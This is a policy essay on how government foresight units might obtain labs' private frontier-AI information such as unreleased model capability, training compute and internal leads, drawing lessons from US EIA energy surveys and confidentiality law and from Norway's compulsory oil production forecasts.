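# How government foresight units can obtain frontier AI information held privately by labs

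## What foresight units do and what AI companies know that they do not

Strategic foresight is the part of government planning that deals with futures nobody can predict with confidence. Foresight units, the public bodies that do this work, describe several ways a subject might develop, and other departments then check whether their policies would work in each case. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has a Foresight team, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a Strategic Foresight Unit. In 2026, both organisations published studies of how artificial intelligence could develop by 2030.

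On most subjects, a foresight unit can work from statistics, published research and interviews. This is harder with AI because the few companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), usually known as labs, keep private much of the best evidence about where the technology is heading. Governments have faced this problem before. Energy ministries needed to know how much oil companies expected to produce, health services needed to know which drugs were coming, and telephone regulators and bank supervisors needed facts that firms preferred to keep private. They got this information through compulsory reports, confidential filings, borrowed staff and examiners stationed inside firms. Whether any of these arrangements would help with AI depends on how foresight units use evidence and which evidence they lack.

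### How foresight units build AI scenarios

Foresight units mostly write scenarios, each of which describes one possible future in enough detail for a policy team to test a plan against it. A capability forecast instead states what AI systems will be able to do, with a date or a probability, such as a 50% chance that by a certain year a model can do a month's programming work unaided.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), updates a set of scenarios the office developed in 2023. For the 2023 set, GO-Science gathered more than 70 experts and identified five "critical uncertainties", meaning important factors that nobody can predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each became an axis with an extreme outcome at either end, giving 32 possible combinations. The team then compared every pair of outcomes and removed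 the inconsistent combinations, a method called morphological analysis. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

For the 2026 edition, GO-Science kept the method, rewrote the evidence, and made job loss a sixth uncertainty, separate from AI adoption. Each scenario is scored from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 on capability because progress slows in both, and they differ mainly in how many companies and countries can compete at the frontier. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues on its recent trend, and the two scenarios differ in what happens to workers. In Take-Off, which scores 5 on capability, AI systems begin to automate AI research, which speeds up their own improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. GO-Science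 did not assess how likely each scenario is. It also left out any response by the British government so that departments could test their own policies in each scenario.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, has a narrower scope. It covers only how capable AI might become, in four scenarios where progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates each scenario on nine indicators of ability, from language to robotic intelligence, using a scale where 5 means roughly human level. In the accelerating scenario, seven of the nine reach 5. The paper also extends a trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. At a 50% success rate, the horizon for software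 tasks had doubled about every seven months. The accelerating scenario assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not let them discount any of the four scenarios, and they assigned no probabilities. Most of the experts they consulted expected an outcome between "slows" and "continues", but all of them considered a wide range plausible. Their evidence stops at October 2025, four months before publication.

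Neither study appears to draw much on private company information. Hobbs and colleagues list nine interviewees, none from an AI company: eight academics and one official of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the OECD's *AI Futures* page, the expert group that reviewed the scenarios includes people from the private sector, but reviewers comment on a text and have no duty to supply figures.

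GO-Science came closer. Its project team had a member from AISI, and AISI was one of 13 government bodies at the workshops. The 16 outside reviewers and advisers included Francesca Rossi of IBM and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, the only one from a frontier lab. Yet the evidence annex draws almost entirely on published work. One possible exception is an AISI paper on the automation of AI research, which GO-Science cites by title and document number. Labs voluntarily give AISI access to models for testing, so the paper may rest on information outsiders cannot see, but the annex does not confirm this. The annex's other evidence on the subject is the kind of information that labs and their parent companies choose to make public, namely a post on X, a news story in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises an AI researcher by 2028, an Amazon product announcement, and a report that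 AI writes up to 30% of Microsoft's code.

### What the labs know

Five kinds of private information would matter to a forecaster. The most obvious is the performance of models that a lab has trained but not released. A lab tests a model during training and for some time afterwards, whereas most outsiders can only start on the day of release. Labs occasionally disclose a little of this information. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared stronger than its best released model and which it did not plan to release.

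Labs also know their models' training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a lab uses to train a model. Hobbs and colleagues lacked this figure for GPT-5 when they tried to judge whether bigger models still bring better results, because OpenAI had not published it. If GPT-5 was much larger than its predecessors and only modestly better, that is evidence of a slowdown, but if it was no larger, it is no evidence on the point. They fell back on prices (10 dollars per million units of output text for GPT-5, against 150 for the earlier GPT-4.5), guessed that OpenAI might have aimed to make the model cheap, and then explained why prices are a poor guide to compute. OpenAI knows the training compute, and it also knows how it divides its computers between training, experiments and paying customers, which bears on how fast the next model will come.

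A third kind of information concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Labs now get much of their progress this way. They know from their own experiments how much a tenfold increase in this training improves performance, and whether skills learned on checkable problems such as mathematics carry over to work that is hard to check. Little of this is public. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce a chart of the compute used for such training, but the steep part of the curve is a projection from one OpenAI claim that the amount grew tenfold between two models released four months apart. The chart's makers fairly call the curve illustrative, but it is the basis for the estimate that this growth would slow by 2026, once it was limited by the total compute available.

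Labs also know how much of their AI research and development their own systems do. They tend to disclose striking numbers that are hard to interpret. More than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own codebase as of May 2026 came from its model Claude, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. That figure doesn't show how much faster research is going, since writing code may not be what holds it up. The trials that Hobbs and colleagues cite on programmers' productivity had opposite results. One found that coding assistants raised the rate of completed tasks by 26%, and another found that experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with them. Those trials used early tools, and a lab could run a better one on its own staff. Anthropic runs a related test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers.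 *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results, in which Model 2 scored 62.8% and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Outside researchers have proposed metrics that every lab could report, which would at least make such numbers comparable.

Labs also know their own plans, including the size and date of the next training run, the chips on order, and whether they mean to sell the result. In GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028 partly because compute runs short. Labs, like foresight units, cannot know whether that will happen, but they know what chips they have ordered for 2027.

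### How thin the public record is

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, shows how the lack of such information affects a forecast. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but found that the data would not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, and instead audited the record as of 12 August 2026.

The audit covers 62 systems: 27 closed ones, which outsiders can use only on the developer's terms, and 35 open-weight ones, which anyone can download. To forecast capability from training compute, an analyst needs figures for both on the same system. Training compute is available for all 35 open-weight systems but missing for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. METR time horizons, the measure of capability, are available for 26 systems, all of them closed. Only seven systems have both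 figures. If the labs had published compute for all their closed systems, 26 would have both.

Costa found two further weaknesses. METR supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%), so an error in its method would affect most of the record. METR has also revised its test. On the seven systems scored with both versions, a gap of one doubling on the old version became a gap of about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). An analyst who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

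The audit has one author and a selected sample. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records the original forecast required, lists four known systems that the sample omits, and warns that the percentages describe this record only. Seven systems are also too few to establish how the two test versions relate. A larger sample would change the percentages, but it would not reveal compute figures that labs withhold. Costa also acknowledges that the labs' private records may be much more complete, in which case companies may routinely make the comparison that outsiders can make for only seven models.

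### Models that stay inside

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. The internal lead is the time by which a lab's best internal model is ahead of the best public one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to Mills. They said many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release these models, and people inside and outside the labs were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

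Mills's sources are anonymous, some are plainly alarmed, and "far more powerful" is too vague to use in a forecast. Still, public events fit their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. In their replies to Mills, the companies did not deny a gap between their internal and released models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which would lengthen the internal lead if training continued at the same pace. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. A delay at that stage also slows internal progress, so it need not lengthen the lead.

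Researchers in the field had expected something like this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven who then worked at frontier companies and four who had left one. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, which is a looser claim.

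In 12 interviews, people said that a lab would not want to give rivals a tool that speeds up research. In 10, they said that compute is scarce and that chips serving customers cannot run experiments. The main argument for release, also made in 10 interviews, was that labs depend on investors and need revenue to show them. Both motives remain, and a lab can satisfy both by selling a weaker version and keeping the stronger one.

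The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruited some of the 25 participants through personal connections, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. They found that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Private evidence could explain the difference, but so could the tendency of believers to join labs and the incentive labs have to talk up their prospects. A foresight unit that interviews eight academics and no lab staff cannot tell which explanation is right and will end up with the academic view.

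Field and colleagues add that their interviewees generally used "internal" to mean models withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies. Officials can therefore know about an internal model if there is some channel for informing them.

### What a six-month lead does to a forecast

A forecaster who takes the best public model for the frontier makes an error that depends on the internal lead and on how fast capability grows. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months and labs' internal models are *L* months ahead of the best public model, the forecaster's estimate of the frontier time horizon is too low by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

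A six-month lead for internal models over public ones is a plausible assumption. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, the public gets systems around six months behind the frontier, and Field and colleagues recall that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows over six months by a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, so a public model with a horizon of 12 hours would correspond to an internal one of about 22 hours. If it doubles every five months, the factor is about 2.3 and the internal horizon would be about 28 hours.

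The doubling time is uncertain. GO-Science uses seven months in its evidence annex, but in its introduction it reports that METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours as of February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or one doubling roughly every three months. This estimate is crude because it uses only two data points, but at that rate a six-month lead means a time horizon nearly four times as long.

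The error is easier to tolerate when expressed in dates. If the trend is steady and the lead stays at six months, the forecaster places every internal milestone six months late, whatever the doubling time, which is acceptable to an official planning for 2030. A growing lead is worse because it makes the measured trend too slow as well as late. If the internal horizon doubles every seven months and the lead has widened from two months to six over the past two years, public models show only 20 months of progress in 24, and the forecaster measures a doubling time of 8.4 months. Projecting two years ahead from the best public model then gives four times today's internal horizon, when the correct figure is nearly eleven times.

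| Assumed case | Forecast from public models is too low by |
|---|---|
| Constant six-month lead, doubling every seven months | a factor of 1.8 |
| Constant six-month lead, doubling every five months | a factor of 2.3 |
| Lead grows from two months to six over two years, doubling every seven months, forecast two years ahead | a factor of 2.7 |

A forecaster who knew the length of the lead at regular dates could correct both kinds of error without seeing any internal scores. The correction matters most for forecasting when AI research automation will take hold, because labs use the internal model to do the research. For forecasts of what the public will be able to buy, the public record is the right one to extrapolate, and the internal result is an early look at the next release.

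Scenario writers need this information less. In GO-Science's slow trajectory, AI systems in 2030 complete tasks that would take an experienced person days, while in the middle trajectory they complete tasks that would take a month or longer. Misjudging a model's abilities by a factor of two would not move it from one trajectory to the other, and the scenarios have no probabilities that could be wrong. Private evidence can still matter at the edge of the range. The OECD's "Progress stalls" scenario assumes a plateau at about the level of 2025, but a lab that was testing a clearly better model that October already knew that the plateau had not begun. In GO-Science's two slow scenarios, AI systems "remain limited at producing novel insights" in 2030, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came five months after the scenarios were published.

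### Three mechanisms and five tests

Governments have three basic ways to get knowledge out of a private firm. A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for another organisation while still employed by their own. A lab's engineer can join a foresight unit, or an official can join a lab. Secondments are good for conveying insiders' judgement, such as what they take seriously and which public figures they dismiss. In a confidential briefing, a firm gives officials information privately, on agreed terms and with no legal duty to do so. The information can be very current, but the firm chooses the subject and can stop giving briefings. Mandated reporting covers information that a firm must file by law, with penalties for refusal or falsehood. Every firm answers the same questions on the same dates, which produces a usable series of figures. However, mandated reporting requires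 a statute, or at least an order under one, and the questions can become outdated. Real arrangements often combine these methods. For example, a bank examiner who works inside the bank has legal powers and also learns from informal conversations with staff.

Five tests determine whether a mechanism would serve a forecaster of AI, and the first is timeliness. At a seven-month doubling time, the measured level rises about 10% each month, and it rose by a factor of about 1.5 in the four months between the OECD's last evidence and its publication. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's risk reports cover events only up to a month before publication, a delay he writes would have seemed fine a year earlier. A capability result is worth little to a forecaster if the delay is longer than the internal lead, because by then a model at least as good is usually on sale. Figures on compute and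 plans stay useful for longer.

Getting truthful information from a lab is difficult because the lab has reasons to exaggerate to investors and to understate the facts to anyone who might regulate it. Penalties for false statements help, as does the power to inspect the records behind a figure. Without these, officials can compare a firm's predictions with what later happened.

Coverage depends on which firms take part and which of the five kinds of information they share. A channel that leaves out the leading lab misses the most advanced AI work. Costa's audit is a reason not to leave either to the labs' goodwill, because the gaps in the public record follow the labs' own disclosure habits, so an analyst cannot treat them as random.

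Labs will talk candidly only if officials can keep their secrets from rivals and foreign intelligence services. Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed worried about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Learning the results of a successful experiment could also save a competitor months of work.

The last test is whether the information reaches the forecasters, which strict secrecy can prevent. AISI's testers do not write scenarios. GO-Science had an AISI official on its project team, which is about as direct a link as a government can arrange, but the only part of that link a reader can trace is one paper with a document number.

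## US energy surveys: compulsory data and published totals

When Arab oil exporters declared an embargo on 17 October 1973, the US government had to share out scarce fuel without reliable figures of its own. By 4 December, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, a new Federal Energy Office was allocating the reduced supplies to refiners and consumers and controlling prices. The government depended on the industry's trade bodies, the American Petroleum Institute and the American Gas Association, for much of what it knew about stocks and reserves. Many people suspected oil companies of holding back supplies to raise prices, and officials had no independent figures to check this. During the First World War, two federal agencies studying whether the industry could meet the Allies' demand for oil had also relied on thin statistics.

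As a remedy, Congress eventually created the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a statistical agency that requires energy companies by law to report figures, uses them to make forecasts and keeps many of them secret. EIA is a useful model for AI because the same agency collects the private data and writes the forecasts.

### Separating the figures from the policy

The *Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974*, which President Nixon signed that May, set up an agency to collect and analyse information on energy reserves, production and demand. EIA's survey forms still cite this Act as the law that makes answers compulsory. The agency also allocated fuel and regulated its price, as the Department of Energy's official history recounts. One of its top priorities was a long-term energy plan, the Project Independence report of November 1974. Companies therefore had to give their figures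 to the office that set their prices. Readers of the agency's forecasts could also wonder whether it had chosen the numbers to suit its plan.

Congress then separated the two jobs. In 1976 it created an Office of Energy Information and Analysis to build forecasting expertise and supply energy information to congressional committees, according to *Information is Power* (2026) by ARI, a policy advocacy group. The office's director held delegated power to enforce data collection, under a provision that remains in the U.S. Code. A year later, the law that founded the Department of Energy replaced the office with EIA.

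The section of the U.S. Code titled *Energy Information Administration* lets the agency's Administrator collect and analyse information without approval from anyone else in the Department of Energy. No other federal official has the right to approve the substance of the agency's statistical or forecasting reports before publication. The President appoints the Administrator with the Senate's consent, but must choose someone whose professional background suits running an energy information system.

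That freedom covers what EIA publishes, but the same section requires the Administrator to promptly give information, including companies' filings, to any other office in the Department that asks for it. In 1977 those offices included the Economic Regulatory Administration, so a company that trusted EIA's statisticians could still worry about regulators reading its answers.

### One form, from the well to the forecast

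Form EIA-914 is the monthly report on production of crude oil, natural gas and lease condensate, a light liquid that comes out of gas wells. EIA selects the operators that must file, mostly large ones, and estimates the output of the rest. Each selected operator reports its monthly production in each state or offshore area. EIA's instructions allow operators to estimate figures they do not keep, but their methods and supporting data should give reasonably accurate results, and EIA may review them.

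A company that fails to file risks criminal fines and civil penalties. Knowingly giving false answers is a separate crime under the general federal law against false statements to an agency. EIA can also check the answers against other records. Oil-producing states collect production figures, largely to levy taxes, and companies pay royalties to landowners on the volumes they extract. An operator that misled EIA would have to mislead the state and the landowners in the same direction, or explain the difference.

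EIA publishes the totals about two months after the month ends and uses them as the starting point for its *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, a monthly forecast that runs to the end of the following year. EIA says the answers to its coal form, EIA-8A, go into both its short-term forecasting system and its long-term National Energy Modeling System, and the results appear in the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* and the *Annual Energy Outlook*. These projections cover the country and the industry, so readers can use them without seeing any single company's return.

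EIA-914 records only what has already happened, but other EIA surveys cover plans. EIA ran ten electric power surveys in 2025, including annual and monthly surveys and a daily one (EIA, 2025). On the annual survey of power plants, owners list the generators they intend to build and when they expect to switch them on, which helps EIA forecast new supply. In September 2026, EIA projected that solar generation would grow by 21% that year and 18% in 2027, and that data centres and new factories would push total electricity use up by 2% in each year (Walton, 2026). A lab's chip orders and the date of its next training run are similar plans, but EIA publishes the plans for individual power plants, and no lab would accept that.

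### What the confidentiality law covers

The strongest protection for companies' answers is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018. An agency that collects information under a CIPSEA pledge may use it only for statistical purposes, which means describing or analysing groups without identifying their members. Without the respondent's consent, the agency may not give an identifiable answer to a regulator, a prosecutor or anyone who files a freedom-of-information request. An employee who wilfully discloses an identifiable answer commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The Act also overrides EIA's duty to share information within the Department of Energy.

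EIA does not use CIPSEA for all its surveys. Its 2018 list of CIPSEA surveys includes EIA-914, the weekly report on underground gas storage, the monthly survey of gas marketers, and the surveys of petrol and diesel prices. The 2016 list also has EIA-914, along with the uranium surveys and the surveys of energy use in homes and commercial buildings. The 2018 list omits two other compulsory forms from the same part of the agency: the coal form EIA-8A and the annual reserves report EIA-23L, in which operators estimate how much oil and gas they will extract from known fields. Companies filing those forms relied on older rules that exempt trade secrets from public release and punish officials who leak them, but do not stop the Department's other offices from asking for the filings.

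Other laws can require an agency to change its CIPSEA pledge. A 2015 act put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of protecting civilian agencies' internet traffic from attack, so EIA had to reword its promise to respondents (*CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice*, 2017). A lab that worries about foreign intelligence services would probably welcome this protection, but it also gives more people access to the systems.

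Outsiders can sometimes work with the protected data. In December 2025, EIA invited comments on the security terms it would require of people seeking access to its confidential records (EIA, 2025). Analysts from a foresight unit in another department could in principle use a similar arrangement, working on the raw filings under EIA's rules and taking away only the results.

### Publishing a total without revealing a firm

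A promise not to publish individual answers is not enough, because a competitor can sometimes work them out from a total. In an industry of two firms, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. Statistical agencies therefore test totals before publishing them, commonly with the p-percent rule. The agency subtracts the two largest firms' figures from the total and suppresses the total if the remainder is less than *p* percent of the largest firm's figure.

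The rule works because the second-largest firm can best estimate the largest firm's figure, by subtracting its own from the total. That estimate is too high by the combined amount of all the smaller firms, and the agency wants the error to be at least *p* percent. The table shows the calculation for two industries, each with a total of 100 and *p* set at 10.

| Firms' figures | Left after removing the two largest | 10% of the largest | Second firm's estimate of the largest | Decision |
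|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 30 | 4 | 70 (true figure 40) | Publish |
| 55, 40, 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 60 (true figure 55) | Suppress |

If an agency withholds one state's total but publishes the national total and every other state's, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction, so the agency has to withhold a second state's total as well.

The p-percent rule assumes that a firm knows nothing about its smaller rivals. A stricter version, the pq rule, assumes that anyone can already estimate each firm's figure to within *q* percent. Suppose that *q* is 10 in the industry that passed the p-percent rule. The second-largest firm can then estimate the combined figure for the three small firms, which is 30, to within 3. It can therefore estimate the largest firm's figure to within 3, which is closer than the 4 that the rule requires, so the agency should suppress a total that the p-percent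 rule allowed it to publish. The pq rule is more realistic for AI, where analysts already estimate labs' computing power from chip sales and satellite pictures of data centres.

### The frontier is a maximum

Labs' computing power can be added up, and some proposals for AI reporting rely on industry-wide totals. With three labs, the p-percent rule at *p* = 10 allows an agency to publish their combined compute if the smallest uses at least a tenth as much as the largest. Publishing this total every quarter would show how fast the industry's main input is growing. Forecasters could not learn the size of the largest training run from it, because that is a single lab's figure. The total also would not fill the gaps Costa found in the public record, since each gap needs its own number.

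Capability is even harder to publish anonymously, because the frontier is whatever the best model can do, and publishing it means publishing one lab's result. Leaving out the lab's name would not help much when only three or four labs could plausibly be in the lead.

An average is safer to publish, since it is only a total divided by the number of firms. If the best internal models of three labs have time horizons of 30, 22 and 18 hours, the average is about 23 hours. If horizons double every seven months, that is two and a half months behind the leader, which is close enough to be useful to a forecaster. But if a breakthrough then takes the leader to 60 hours while the others stay where they are, the average rises to only 33 hours and is nearly six months behind. An average is therefore least accurate as a guide to the leader when one lab pulls ahead, which is the event a forecaster would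 most want to know about.

An agency could instead publish a range. If it announced that the best internal horizon was between 24 and 36 hours, rivals could not narrow it further, and a forecaster would know the frontier to within about four months of progress. This seems to me the most promising option for a regular published series, although every lab would learn from a sudden jump of two ranges that a competitor had made a large advance.

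The agency could also analyze confidential filings itself and publish only the result, such as a single estimate of how much the time horizon lengthens for each tenfold increase in training compute. It could base this estimate on the closed models for which Costa's audit found no compute figures. EIA does much the same with its forecasts, feeding company returns into a model and publishing only the projections.

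### The cryptocurrency survey of 2024

Despite its legal powers, EIA was quickly defeated when it tried to rush a survey. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency sending the same questions to ten or more people or firms must normally invite public comments and then get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which takes months. In an emergency, OMB can approve a survey for up to six months without public comments.

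In January 2024 EIA got emergency approval for a compulsory monthly survey of cryptocurrency miners, companies that run large halls of computers to earn digital coins. It wanted to know where the sites were, how much electricity they used and how much computing they did. It argued that the survey was urgent because the price of bitcoin had risen by about half in three months, which encouraged more mining when winter cold could strain the grid.

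The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued in a federal court in Texas on 22 February. They called the survey rushed and invasive, Kearney reported for Reuters two years later. On 23 February the judge temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that there was no real emergency. EIA settled on 1 March, agreeing to drop the emergency survey, destroy any answers it had received and start again with a public notice if it wanted the data.

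The court never decided whether EIA could compel miners to answer, so the case shows only that EIA chose a weak procedure. It is still a warning for anyone who wants to survey AI labs quickly, because labs have more money for lawyers than miners do, and the claim that the technology is moving fast is close to the argument that failed in Texas.

EIA used the emergency route again in February 2026, when OMB took one day to approve a compulsory supplement to the power plant survey, this time addressed to state agencies. The Maine Attorney General (2026), with other states' attorneys general, objected that nobody had a chance to comment.

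### Surveying data centres

EIA has moved more slowly on data centres. According to its press release (2026), it launched voluntary pilot studies on 25 March 2026 in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. It had identified 196 companies there and asked each for figures on at least one data centre. Administrator Tristan Abbey told Kearney that the pilots would build a "patchwork quilt" of knowledge before a main survey.

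Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA for compulsory annual reports on data centres' hourly, annual and peak electricity use and the prices they pay (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In his reply of 9 April, EIA's Administrator (2026) said that the pilots had to be voluntary under the type of approval EIA was using, and that their results would not count as official statistics but would show EIA which questions produce good answers. He planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states, to finish by 30 September, and then a compulsory national survey. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centres.

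EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, about 1,400 sites, and that each return would take nearly nine hours to complete. EIA would publish only totals, under CIPSEA. Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and EIA intends to run the survey later that year, with questions about 2026. The notice leaves open whether answers will be compulsory, despite the Administrator's promise in April. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots, so it is not yet clear how many of the 196 companies replied.

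On 1 December, Congress also passed an act that requires EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, its annual survey of electric utilities, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Utilities meter the electricity they sell and have little reason to understate it, so their answers would be a check on the data centres' own.

For now, forecasters estimate data centres' electricity use from outside. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) combines planned shipments of computing equipment with models of how much power each device draws. It estimates that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. A count of actual use would at least give such forecasts a measured starting point.

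### What would carry over to AI labs

Compute is the closest match to oil. It has an agreed unit, and a lab's purchases leave records with chip makers, cloud companies and utilities, so an agency could check a lab's return as EIA can check a well operator's. As proposed, the data-centre survey will not show how much compute each lab uses, because building operators file the returns and a lab that rents its computers may share a building with other customers. An agency would have to get that figure from the labs or the cloud companies.

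There is no such second record for checking AI capability. A lab's internal test score depends on which tasks it chose, how many attempts the model had and how much the lab spent on each. An official could verify the score only by seeing the test logs or running the test again. METR's revision of its time-horizon test shows how easily a change in method can look like a change in the speed of progress. An agency would need to define the measurement as carefully as EIA defines a barrel before it could compel answers, and then revise the definition more often than EIA does.

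EIA-914 would be fast enough to track capability, since a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 22% during its two-month delay. An annual survey like EIA-872 would be too slow for capability, because the horizon more than triples in a year, but it would still be useful for compute. The time needed to start a survey is a bigger obstacle. If EIA keeps to its timetable, its first national survey of data centres will come three years after the failed cryptocurrency survey.

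A promise to use the data only for statistics would probably make labs more candid, since their filings could not become evidence against them. But the agency could not act on what it learned. If a lab reported that an unreleased model could do most of its researchers' work, the forecasters could use that in an industry-wide projection, but they could not tell a regulator which lab had reported it.

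## Norwegian oil and gas: compulsory forecasts checked against outcomes

EIA mostly requires American companies to report past production. Norway also requires oil companies to forecast each field's production and costs over the field's lifetime. The state records what the fields then produce, so researchers have compared 25 years of forecasts with the outcomes. They found that companies overestimated production and were overconfident in their forecasts, and they worked out how to correct both errors.

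### The yearly return

Regulations under Norway's petroleum law require every operator, the company that runs a field for its owners, to file a return by 15 October each year. Operators file with the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, the state agency for oil and gas resources (the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate until 2024). The return is known as the RNB, after the revised national budget that the government presents each May. According to the Directorate's *RNB Framework*, the government also bases its petroleum and environmental policies partly on these figures.

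The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Data Reporting Phase* sets out what the forecasts must contain. For each project, an operator gives expected, low and high estimates of how much oil and gas it will recover. There should be a 90% chance of recovering at least the low estimate and a 10% chance of recovering at least the high one. For most oil projects, operators also give expected, low and high estimates for each future year. They also forecast investment, running costs, emissions, the number of wells and monthly sales for the coming year.

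Some of these forecasts are speculative. Operators report projects they have not yet decided to carry out. For places they have not yet drilled, they multiply the expected volume by the chance of finding anything. They must also estimate how much more oil future technology will let them extract from a field, giving a low figure for moderate progress and a high one for rapid progress. An operator must explain any change of more than 5% in its estimate of recoverable resources since the previous year, and any change of more than 10% in its forecast for any one of the next ten years.

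Offshore Norge, the industry association, maintains the templates. The Directorate decides what companies must report and runs software that checks each return for errors. It does not count a return as received until the return passes this check.

Staff then compare the return with what they know from following the work on each field. They use either the operator's figures or their own, for example when they expect a project to move more slowly (Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, *ODs prognoser for petroleumsvirksomheten til utarbeidelsen av Revidert nasjonalbudsjett (RNB)*, 2017). They add an estimate for undiscovered oil and gas and send the combined forecast to the energy ministry, which passes it to the finance ministry. The agency does not normally recalculate the profitability of fields already in production. It did so in 2015 for Goliat, a field that was late and far over budget, but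 did not send the result to the ministry.

Companies' returns are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate publishes each field's reserves, the oil and gas originally in the ground, and the investment linked to the reserves, but it keeps yearly production forecasts for individual fields confidential. Public forecasts give national totals, such as the forecast to 2035 in Norskpetroleum's *Production forecasts*. The Directorate has also written three scenarios for production up to 2050, so the staff who receive companies' private forecasts work in the same agency as the scenario writers.

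Each month the Directorate also publishes how far national output differed from its own forecast. Total output was 4.6% above forecast in April 2026 (Norwegian Offshore Directorate, *Production figures April 2026*, 2026), 4% below in September (Offshore Engineer, *Norway Misses September Oil and Gas Production Forecast*, 2026) and 1.8% above in October (Offshore Engineer, *Norway's Oil and Gas Production Beats October Estimates*, 2026). These errors are small, but most of the output comes from fields that are already running, and errors on individual fields partly cancel out. Forecasting output from an unbuilt field is much harder.

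### How good were the companies' forecasts?

*Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020) was the first public test of those harder forecasts. The Directorate gave the researchers the filings under a confidentiality agreement, and they named no company or field. They compared the forecast each operator filed just after deciding to invest with the field's actual oil production, which Norway publishes.

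Of the 85 fields approved between 1995 and 2017, 56 had usable data. Production began 202 days late on average. The researchers shifted each forecast to the year production started, so that a late start would not count as a shortfall. They then added up production over the first four years, since early production matters most to a project's value and companies often make new investments later. The low and high estimates needed for this comparison were available for 32 fields.

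Of those 32 fields, 27 produced less than the expected value. If the estimates had been sound, about three fields would have produced less than the low estimate and about 26 would have fallen between the low and high estimates. The actual numbers were 19 and 10. About 30% of the fields produced less than half of what their operators had expected.

Bratvold and colleagues' method probably makes the companies' ranges look narrower than they were. To get a four-year range, they fitted a probability distribution to each year's forecast and added the variances. This treats the years as independent, but a reservoir that produces less than forecast in one year usually does so in the others, so the true four-year range should be wider. Early guidelines also did not tell companies what probability the low and high estimates should represent, so some companies may have meant a narrower range. Neither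 point explains why 27 fields fell below the expected value.

Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, repeated the test on 71 fields, 66 of which had four years of production. They recovered filings that the earlier study had discarded because of misprints, and for most fields they used the operators' own cumulative estimates, which avoids the problem of adding up yearly estimates. The companies' forecasts were somewhat better in this test but still far off.

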